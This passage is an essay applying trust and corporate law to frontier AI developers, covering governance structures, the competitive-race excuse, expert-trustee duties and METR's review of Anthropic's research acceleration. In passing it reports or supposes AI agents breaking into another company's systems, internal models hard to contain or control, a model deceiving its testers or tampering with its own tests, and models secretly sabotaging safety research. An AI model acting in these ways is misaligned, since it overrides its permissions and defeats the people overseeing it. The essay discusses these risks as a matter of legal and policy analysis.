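Their leading example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let an independent board protect the brand's social mission, and for two decades the two sides settled their disputes privately. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because it thought sales in Israel were inconsistent with that mission. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave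 the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors endangered the investors' money, lost their own seats and left Altman in charge. Several safety-minded researchers later left. The warning is fair, but it rests on two cases, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge the directors may have fired Altman for reasons other than safety. Their account also fits the amoral drift theory fairly well, because the directors failed only after employees and Microsoft resisted.

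Those who guard against an irreversible danger may need powers less drastic than firing the chief executive. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, can now halt a single model, and employees seem less likely to threaten mass resignation over a delayed product than over the chief executive's firing.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's kill switch because it should discourage trustees from acting unreasonably. They doubt that investors would use it if humanity were truly at risk. That is optimistic, because investors would first have to agree that the risk was real, and much of the evidence would be inside the company. More plausibly, they doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much good alone, because competitors without guardians would rush to take the business those companies turned down.

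### The companies' case

Anthropic argues that its structure will help the board balance competing interests honestly, because the trustees have no financial stake and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Its advisers describe the stockholders' power over the Trust as a failsafe. The majority needed to use that power rises over time because the company will need firmer commitments as its technology becomes more powerful. ABC News reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

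OpenAI has argued that donations and capped profits could not pay for developing artificial general intelligence. Both companies can also fairly argue that a structure investors refuse to fund would protect nobody, because the leading models would then come from companies without guardians.

In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) welcome the "significant protection and flexibility" that boards now have. Their law firm is working on Anthropic's share offering. They are right about the flexibility, and a board that wants to be careful needs it.

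Lévesque is much less impressed. She compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose legal structures differ widely, and concludes that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". She argues that AI is so expensive that each company has to satisfy the people who pay for it. "Any" is an overstatement, since OpenAI shelved a model over safety concerns in 2026. But if a traditional corporation and two public benefit corporations behave much alike, legal form probably affects their behavior less than the companies suggest.

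Delaware law lets a company adopt stricter terms. Its certificate could provide that failing to balance counts as disloyalty, so that directors who fell outside the safe harbor might have to pay damages. The certificate or bylaws could also require the company to publish its public benefit statement every year and have an outsider certify it. An investor could test a developer's commitment by asking why it had not adopted these terms.

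## The T.J. Hooper and the excuse that everyone does the same

A developer that has not adopted stricter safety terms can argue that its competitors haven't either. The owner of two tugboats made much the same argument about radios, and a federal court rejected it in 1932.

### Two barges off New Jersey

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. On March 8 a government station broadcast a forecast of strong easterly winds. LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper* names four other tugs on the same route that took shelter behind the Delaware breakwater that evening, partly because of the broadcast. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radios, so their captains never heard the forecast. Both tugs sailed on into a gale, and two barges sank.

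The barge owner sued the tugs' owner and won. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York upheld the result, although he accepted that tugs did not generally carry radios. Casebriefs notes that the sets on other tugs were partly toys, and that the owners neither supplied nor supervised them. But a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable. Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that courts must decide what care requires because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

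Hand did not need to go that far to decide the case. Some tugs had radios and some did not, and he thought it enough that those who saw the need "were right, and the others too slack." This narrower reason is easier to apply to AI, because once one developer takes a precaution, its competitors can't easily call it impractical.

The case is about negligence, so people injured by a model could cite it directly in a suit against the developer. It applies to the duties of directors and trustees only by analogy.

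### How custom counts for fiduciaries

Custom carries more weight in fiduciary law, because its standard of care compares the fiduciary with other people. Justice Putnam's rule compared trustees with prudent people investing their own money, and a Delaware court is unlikely to find gross negligence in a director who does what every other board does. American courts have traditionally judged doctors in a similar way in negligence cases, by the customary practice of their profession.

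But the trustee profession had also lagged, during the decades when it avoided shares. A trustee in 1975 could have satisfied a judge by doing what every bank did and still have served the beneficiaries badly.

Following custom therefore gives a director a fairly good defense against a lawsuit, but it is much weaker evidence that she has done what she should.

### What AI developers customarily do

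The main safety custom among frontier developers is to publish a safety framework, a set of rules linking a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had kept the promise. Six others had made the promise but had not published a framework.

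The researchers, who work at the safety organization SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

That last figure is the most useful for Hand's argument, because at least one competitor had already put each of those practices in writing. Anthropic, for example, described in some detail a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median score for having one was zero. Seven of the twelve frameworks had nothing on internal audit. Like a tug's radio, such precautions are cheap. No company would fall behind in the race by appointing a risk officer, so "too slack" seems a fair description of those that hadn't.

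Even the best of the twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and almost none had a process for finding types of danger they had not already listed. No competitor offers a good example to copy on either point, so a critic would have to rely on Hand's broader claim that an entire industry can be wrong.

Stelling and colleagues scored documents, not behavior, so a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. For example, xAI had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores are now somewhat dated, since Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, so a young industry was likely to score badly against it.

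### When a rival lowers its standards

Some frameworks make competitors' behavior part of the standard. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's current policy has a similar effect because it uses marginal risk, so Anthropic's model appears to add less danger when its rivals' models are more dangerous.

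Hand judged the less careful tugs by the more careful ones, but these clauses let a company judge its safeguards by those of less careful rivals. Suppose a company's safeguards miss 1 dangerous request in 100 and a rival's miss 10. The company could loosen its safeguards until they missed 9, and they would still be stronger than the rival's. If another rival then released a model whose safeguards missed 50, the company could loosen its own until they missed 49. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry's standards weaken over time.

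The argument for such clauses is strongest when the danger is misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, refusing him protects few people. The argument is much weaker for accidents, because a second model that might escape human control adds to the risk from the first, and the rival's carelessness doesn't make the second model safer.

### The competitive excuse at its strongest

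Slowing down is a far more expensive precaution than appointing a risk officer, and many people who build frontier models say they would like to do it but can't do it alone. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison puts the number of signatures at 1,324. The signatories wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

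They cited "intense competitive pressure" as their reason for turning to governments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports this as an acknowledgment that no company can risk easing off alone. Anthropic had made the same argument in June. Olson and Schechner quote its warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and its observation that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

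The best version of the excuse is that a company that pauses loses money, staff and influence over how the industry develops, while a developer that worries less about safety builds the dangerous model anyway, perhaps a few months later. The public then bears the same risk or a greater one. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its directors must also balance stockholders' financial interests against the public's interests. A futile pause would cost stockholders money without helping the public.

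Governments can make the same argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, said the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause." Dario Amodei used to agree. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January Amodei thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on.

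By September he had changed his mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed a plan with three steps:

- each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have;
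- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, because the rest of the plan needs other companies or governments to take part.

This argument is better than the tug owner's, because a tug that sheltered from the storm saved its own barges whatever the other tugs did, while a developer that waits can't protect anyone from a rival's model. Hand answered the claim that nobody else takes a precaution, but he did not have to consider whether taking it would make any difference.

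### Two developers

Suppose two developers are equally advanced. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both race, 9% if one slows down, and 2% if both slow down. The first developer to slow down removes one percentage point of risk, and the second removes seven. The excuse is right that slowing down first achieves little by comparison.

What A should do depends on how large a loss it considers a catastrophe to be. Suppose a company that slows alone loses business worth 30 to its rival, but neither loses anything if both slow. The table gives A's average result for three sizes of loss from a catastrophe.

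| What they do | Chance of catastrophe | A's result if a catastrophe costs 300 | If it costs 1,000 | If it costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10% | −30 | −100 | −500 |
| Only A slows | 9% | −57 | −120 | −480 |
| Only B slows | 9% | +3 | −60 | −420 |
| Both slow | 2% | −6 | −20 | −100 |

If the loss is 300, A does better by racing no matter what B does. B is in the same position, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 1,000, A does best by copying B, so the two companies mainly need to trust each other. If the loss is 5,000, A should slow down even if B won't.

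Axios calls the real race a "classic prisoner's dilemma". That may be accurate for companies that count only their own losses, but a steward who counts the public's losses has much more to weigh against the burden of slowing. Hand later wrote, in a 1947 case about another barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, that a precaution is due when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If A slows alone, it gives up 30 and reduces the risk by one percentage point, so it owes that precaution once the harm exceeds 3,000.

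In dollars, the same percentage point is an expected loss of $34 trillion, since it means a 1% chance of death for every American. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products. One company's lead must be worth far less than the entire market. If a company could really take the risk from 10% to 9% by slowing down on its own, it would be well worth doing.

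The excuse justifies racing, then, only if A's delay would barely reduce the risk or would increase it. If B is careless and the delay puts B in front, the risk could rise, perhaps from 10% to 11%. Nobody has measured this effect, and the figures in the example are invented. But a steward who relies on the excuse is making a claim about the size of the effect, and she should write down her estimate and her reasons.

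### Seeking a joint limit

A and B both do better if both slow down than if both race, however large the loss. So even a selfish company has reason to accept a limit that also binds its rivals. It can ask for that limit without losing its lead, because it can keep working until they agree.

Trying to arrange a joint slowdown is worthwhile even if the chance of success is modest. Moving from a race to a joint slowdown removes eight percentage points of risk, so an effort with a one-in-eight chance of achieving it lowers expected risk by one point, as much as slowing alone does. Even if competition excuses a steward for not stopping alone, it can't excuse her for never trying to get everyone to stop together. Trans Union's directors made a similar mistake when they treated Pritzker's deadline as fixed and never asked for more time.

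Trying could mean promising publicly to slow down if named rivals do so under the same checks. Such a promise depends on each side's confidence that the other is keeping it. In the example, with a loss of 1,000, A should keep its word unless it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be secretly racing. With a loss of 300, A would gain by cheating even if B were honest, so only an enforced limit would hold. Inspectors help in both situations, which is why Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any agreement. Puel describes Anthropic's commitment as the first unilateral measure of its kind by a developer, though a modest one.

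Antitrust law may also prohibit competitors from privately agreeing to hold back products, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. But companies can lawfully ask a government to impose the same limit on all of them.

In 2026 it also became harder to claim that rivals would refuse to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei's September essay, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and Altman had already said that OpenAI helped to shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace until shared safety bars are established", as quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026). That summer the US government held up models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan describes the process as chaotic, with few rules,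 but it showed that one authority could restrain two competitors at once.

A company can publicly support a limit it doesn't want, so its lobbying is a better test of whether it wants one. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A developer can't use competition to excuse its speed while opposing rules that would bind its competitors. Anthropic has a better record here. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory testing by outsiders and for government power to block dangerous releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

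Karpf distrusts the proposal to slow the race because Anthropic was winning it, and was about to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive made the proposal. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A limit could certainly protect the leader's position, but that is a good reason to have a government design the limit and not much of a reason to go without one.

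A limit on American companies would still not bind Chinese ones. How much this matters depends on how long the safety work would take. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects the work to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Neither has much evidence on how quickly alignment research will progress, but a steward should support talks with China on either view. The two governments have at least taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

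### Harm that others would do anyway

Courts are reluctant to accept a trustee's defence that her conduct made no difference. In the English case *Keech v. Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The child had apparently lost nothing, and any stranger could have taken the lease, but the court made the trustee hand it over to the child. The judge feared that if trustees could take leases for themselves after a refusal, few would get leases renewed for their beneficiaries.

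The reasoning in *Keech* fits the AI race well, although the case was about the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care. If a developer is allowed to race whenever no joint limit is available, it has little reason to help create one. The developer is also the one claiming that no limit is available, and outsiders can't easily check that claim.

The argument for a safer leader is different because it depends on improving what other companies do. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the front pushes others to copy its methods. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

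One of those effects lowers the risk and the other raises it. Suppose the risk is 10% with a careless leader and 7% with a careful one, before counting the added risk from a faster race. If the careful company's presence adds two percentage points, the total is 9% and it was right to compete. If it adds four, the total is 11% and everyone would have been safer without it.

The evidence on whether rivals copy a company's safety practices is mixed. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and by the end of 2025 eleven other companies had one. But most of them had not copied Anthropic's risk officer role, which would have been cheap and easy. The evidence on how much a company speeds up its rivals is no better. A steward may rely on the safer-leader argument, but she should be able to name what her rivals adopted because of her company and estimate how much faster it made them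 move.

### The delay of Mythos

Anthropic has delayed the general release of a model at least once, even though many customers would have paid for it and competitors were close behind. On April 7, 2026, the company revealed that the unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, though he doesn't say how much. Anthropic survived the delay comfortably. By September, Karpf was describing the company as ahead of OpenAI, with two profitable quarters in a row. This is only one case, and a weaker company might have suffered more, but it is evidence against the claim that no developer can afford to hold back a finished model.

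It is much weaker evidence about slowing development, which is what *Pacing the Frontier* was about. Anthropic still had Mythos and could use it for its own research while the public waited. In June the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. A company that delays a training run also delays every later model that would have built on it, so it probably gives up more than one that delays only a release. OpenAI's pauses in training the same year are closer to slowing development.

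The danger from Mythos was also easy to demonstrate. Banks and governments could see why they needed time to fix their software, and some may have trusted Anthropic more for waiting. A developer worried that its model might secretly sabotage safety research would have less evidence to show them. Anthropic later suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for several weeks that summer, but this doesn't count as voluntary restraint because export controls required it.

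## Bartlett v. Barclays Bank and the higher standard for expert trustees

Frontier developers understand their models better than outsiders do, whereas a tug owner needed no special knowledge to buy a radio. Trust law holds people to a higher standard if they have unusual skill or claim to have it. The leading English case is *Bartlett v. Barclays Bank Trust Co.* (1980), in which a bank had to compensate a family trust for a loss the bank could easily have prevented.

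### What Barclays failed to ask

Sir Herbert Bartlett's trust owned 99.8% of his family's property company, and Barclays was the only trustee. The company's directors were two surveyors, an accountant and a solicitor, none of whom the bank had appointed. When the trust wanted to raise cash by selling shares to the public, merchant bankers advised that the sale would go better if the company developed property as well as managing it. The bank agreed, as long as the beneficiaries' income did not suffer.

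The directors then pursued two speculative developments. One succeeded, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Trust in me*. For the other, at the Old Bailey in London, they paid more for buildings than they were worth as investments, hoping to redevelop the site. The directors needed planning permission, willing sellers and a lender, and had no assurance of getting any. They never got planning permission, and the trust lost heavily.

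The bank had relied only on the annual accounts, the chairman's statement, the annual meetings and the lunches afterwards. Justice Brightman held that this was too little for the owner of nearly all the shares. The bank had to learn of trouble in time to use its votes, though he did not insist on a seat on the board, since copies of the minutes or monthly accounts might have been enough. He found that the directors would have followed any reasonable policy the bank wanted, so it could have stopped the project without replacing any of them.

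Brightman accepted that trustees may take prudent risks and make honest mistakes. But he called the Old Bailey project a gamble, and he gave little weight to the view of Stock Conversion, the company's wealthy partner in the project, that the risk was acceptable. He also relied on an 1886 ruling that a trustee should take the care a prudent person would take when investing for "other people for whom he felt morally bound to provide". By analogy, an AI founder's comfort with a large risk would carry little weight, as Stock Conversion's did.

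### Why professionals owe more

Brightman thought it would be unjust to expect much expertise from a relative who becomes a trustee out of family duty, probably unpaid. A trust company has trained staff, deals with trusts every day and, in his words, advertises itself as "above ordinary mortals". He reasoned that, just as a professional breaks a contract by not using the skill he claims to have, a trust company should pay for any loss a trust suffers because the company did not use the special skill it claimed.

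This part of the ruling has a weaker foundation than its fame suggests, because the bank's lawyer did not dispute the higher standard and Brightman held that the bank had failed even the ordinary one. In 1984 another English judge, Justice Webster, held that a professional who claimed unusually high skill still owed only the care of an ordinary competent practitioner. Parliament has since settled the point for trustees in the Trustee Act 2000. *Part I The Duty of Care* requires a court to consider any special knowledge or experience that a trustee "has or holds himself out as having".

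Families can give up some of this protection. The Ontario Bar Association's *Zhang Hong Li and others v DBS Bank* describes "anti-Bartlett" clauses, which excuse trustees from supervising a company the trust owns. Hong Kong's highest court upheld one in 2019. But IFC Review's *This epic saga of greed and great wealth gained and lost* notes that the clause did not apply if the trustee actually knew the company's managers were dishonest.

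Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation are in much the same position as Barclays was, because their power to choose directors could let them stop a bad project without running the business. If a court applied *Bartlett* to them by analogy, they would need regular reports on dangerous capabilities and incidents, early enough to act. Under Anthropic's policy, executives share their decisions with the Trust after making them, which may be too late if a decision is irreversible.

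### The American rules

American courts adopted the higher standard unevenly. Counsel Stack's *Killey Trust* recounts that Pennsylvania's high court declined to rule on the question in 1930 and took it up only in 1974. Around the same time, Laurino's *Investment Responsibility of Professional Trustees* reported that New York did not hold professional trustees to a higher standard.

Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, as printed by the Florida House of Representatives, a fiduciary who has special skills, or was chosen because she claimed to have them, has a duty to use them. *Financial Advisers Can't Overlook the Prudent Investor Rule* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2016) quotes similar wording from the American Law Institute's Restatement, which also covers "special facilities". That phrase suits AI developers well, because they have computing power and access to unreleased models that outside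 researchers lack. A developer couldn't meet such a duty by pointing to what its competitors do, because the duty depends on its own skill.

Federal pension law is stricter. Under ERISA, as printed in govinfo's *Fiduciary duties*, pension fiduciaries must act with the care and skill of a prudent person "familiar with such matters". A beginner who never claimed expertise must still meet that standard or find help. If the same rule applied to AI, a director could not excuse a poor decision by saying she was new to the technology.

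### The director who knew the price was too low

In company law, too, a court has judged an expert more harshly than his colleagues. The case, *In re Emerging Communications, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (Jacobs 2004), arose from a buyout by Jeffrey Prosser, who controlled Emerging Communications, the owner of the telephone company in the US Virgin Islands. In 1998 he bought out the other stockholders at $10.25 a share. Jacobs put the fair value at $38.05.

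Every director except Prosser, who abstained, had voted for the deal. Prosser had hidden the company's latest financial projections from the board's special committee, whose financial adviser called the price fair. Most of the directors could plausibly say they had relied on that advice, but Salvatore Muoio could not. He had worked for years as a securities analyst covering telecommunications, and Jacobs thought Muoio knew the industry at least as well as the adviser did. Muoio admitted that the price was at the low end of fair value, and he had told the committee's chairman that Prosser might pay up to $20, but he voted for the deal without objecting.

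Under the company's exculpation clause, Muoio would have paid nothing if he had merely been careless. But Jacobs concluded, with some reluctance, that Muoio had either put Prosser's interests first or knowingly ignored the risk to the other stockholders. Muoio was on a $200,000 annual retainer from one of Prosser's companies and had recently sought a further fee of up to $2 million. Four directors with less financial expertise, among them a former ambassador and a former aide to President Kennedy, escaped liability because Jacobs found them careless at worst.

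Mondaq's *Emerging Communications enhanced director liability for experts* reads the ruling as holding Muoio to a higher standard. That reading is accurate but incomplete, because his expertise mattered mainly as evidence of what he knew, and his ties to Prosser gave him a motive for ignoring it. An equally expert director without those ties might well have escaped liability. Muoio also had to prove that he had been no worse than careless, because a controlling stockholder had pushed through an unfair deal. A stockholder who challenged an ordinary AI release would bear the burden of proof instead.

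### How skill differs from knowledge

A more skilled steward should do more before she decides. Suppose a developer employs researchers who can look inside a model for signs that it is deceiving its testers. A small company without such researchers might act prudently by running standard tests, but this developer should also have its researchers examine the model. If it doesn't, it can be at fault even if it never learns of a problem. Barclays knew very little about the Old Bailey project, and Brightman treated that ignorance as the bank's breach of duty.

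People who know about a danger can't claim later that nobody could have foreseen it, even if they lack expertise. A director with no technical training may not know how to test a model for sabotage, but once the safety team tells her that the model tampered with its own tests, she can't approve the release and later use that excuse.

### What insiders have said

Anthropic's directors can hardly claim that they never considered the possibility of catastrophe. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, the company's registration statement contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". Lawyers write such disclosures broadly to protect a company from lawsuits by its investors, so the phrase is evidence that the directors knew of the danger, but not that they thought it likely.

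Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. They also report his statement that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The missing plan may matter more to a director than the percentage, because she can ask management whether a plan exists and, if it does, read it. In the same month, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the companies were "gambling with our lives".

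On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

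The Axios report is closest to what Muoio knew, because it concerns particular models and how they behaved. Hubinger's estimate covers all AI over ten years, so on its own it is more like the newspaper columns about house prices that failed to help Citigroup's stockholders. Even the Axios report describes employees' opinions without including the test results. But Brightman held that Barclays knew enough to start asking questions, and the same is surely true of a director who reads that her own staff consider a model unsafe. She should ask for the results and find out who disagrees with them.

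### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

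The choice of law lets the nonprofits avoid fiduciary claims, which belong mainly to stockholders. The leaders' warnings could also help the nonprofits. A company can't easily call a danger science fiction in court if its chief executive has described it in public, and a judge who feels unable to choose between rival experts can at least begin with the defendants' own statements.

But a warning that AI could be catastrophic does not show that any one company's conduct is unfair. The leaders could reply that they issued the warnings to win support for rules covering everyone, and that the danger would be greater if they left the field to less careful rivals. The nonprofits would then need evidence from each company's test results and internal decisions showing what it did after recognizing the danger.

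### Builders as forecasters

Developers might object that knowing how to build a model does not make anyone good at predicting catastrophe. *Emerging Communications* gives this objection some support. John Vondras, one of the directors who escaped liability, was an engineer with more than 25 years in telecommunications. He probably understood telephone networks better than Muoio did, but the board had to decide what the company was worth, and Muoio was the expert on that.

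Someone who trains models, as Coxon did, may be more like Vondras. Hubinger is closer to Muoio, since his team's job is to test whether Anthropic's safety methods fail. But even Hubinger has no past AI catastrophes to calculate from, so a court should not treat the 10% figure as a measurement.

A steward who doubts an estimate may still have to act on it. Suppose she thinks a 10% estimate has only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and that otherwise there is no danger. She still faces a 1% risk, or 80 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. One release would account for only part of that, but even that part is more than enough reason to investigate.

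If the objection is right and nobody can predict a catastrophe, a developer's experts can't know that the chance of one is negligible either. Suppose a company has held itself out to regulators and customers as skilled enough to judge its own models safe. If something goes wrong, it should not be able to plead that nobody could have assessed the danger.

### Punishing candor

The more troubling objection is that companies will learn to keep quiet. Jacobs used Muoio's own testimony and his private remark about $20 against him. A suit that relies on leaders' warnings would likewise put the most pressure on the most open companies, which gives their lawyers a reason to advise silence.

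The skill rule reduces this incentive to stay silent, because a developer that says nothing is still responsible for what a competent expert would have found. Barclays did not escape liability by failing to ask for information. Silence also has legal risks, since a company selling shares to the public must disclose important dangers to investors. But silence would still help a developer somewhat, because outsiders would find it harder to prove what it knew or should have discovered.

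Courts could limit the harm by treating public warnings somewhat like repairs made after an accident. American rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using such repairs to prove negligence, partly so that owners will not be afraid to make them. A similar rule for warnings would protect an executive who speaks openly about AI in general, but plaintiffs could still use the test results for a particular model. The rule would also weaken suits like Public Citizen's, which may be justified if it keeps researchers speaking openly.

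Even without such a rule, Jacobs faulted Muoio for failing to argue against the deal and then voting for it, not for telling the chairman that the price was low. A developer that warns of a danger, tests for it and holds the model back until it has an answer would do what Jacobs expected of Muoio.

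## METR's review of Anthropic and outside assessments as evidence of care

A director who doubts her staff's judgment can ask an outsider to check it. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

No court has ruled on whether an outside assessment like this helps show that a steward took care. But company directors have relied for decades on bankers' letters about the price of a merger, and physicists have at least twice assessed whether a new machine might destroy the Earth. In both fields, the reviewers often had a stake in the answer.

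### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The speed of research matters for safety because people may lose track of what is happening when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's policy therefore sets a warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace at which the company's models improve.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. The team also saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

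Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. The team would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit about equally well. When the team included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. A reader with only the benchmark results could reasonably think that the pace had hardly changed or that it had nearly tripled.

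The team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had sped up their own work about twelvefold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how both could be true. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons that growth in the computing power used for training has not sped up, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If software ideas depend equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments, labor has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings her rough estimate to tenfold. On this account, a company that has just doubled its pace has already handed a large share of its research to AI.

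### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

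The reason is serious, because a public guide to speeding up AI research would make the race worse. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the same details from its rivals, and it alone decided what to remove. An official or a second evaluator could read the full version without revealing those details to rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

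METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. One team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict checked their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially or operationally. METR nearly meets the financial part of that standard, but its review depended on access that Anthropic can withdraw. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

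### The August risk report

METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below twofold, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the private report's indicators.

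In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold by then. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed it.

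Anthropic's public statement was therefore probably accurate, but it gave readers the wrong impression. A board told only that the figure is "less than two" could move on without asking what the company plans to do once it exceeds two, a question the board would ask if it knew that the estimate was 1.97 and that the true figure may already be above two.

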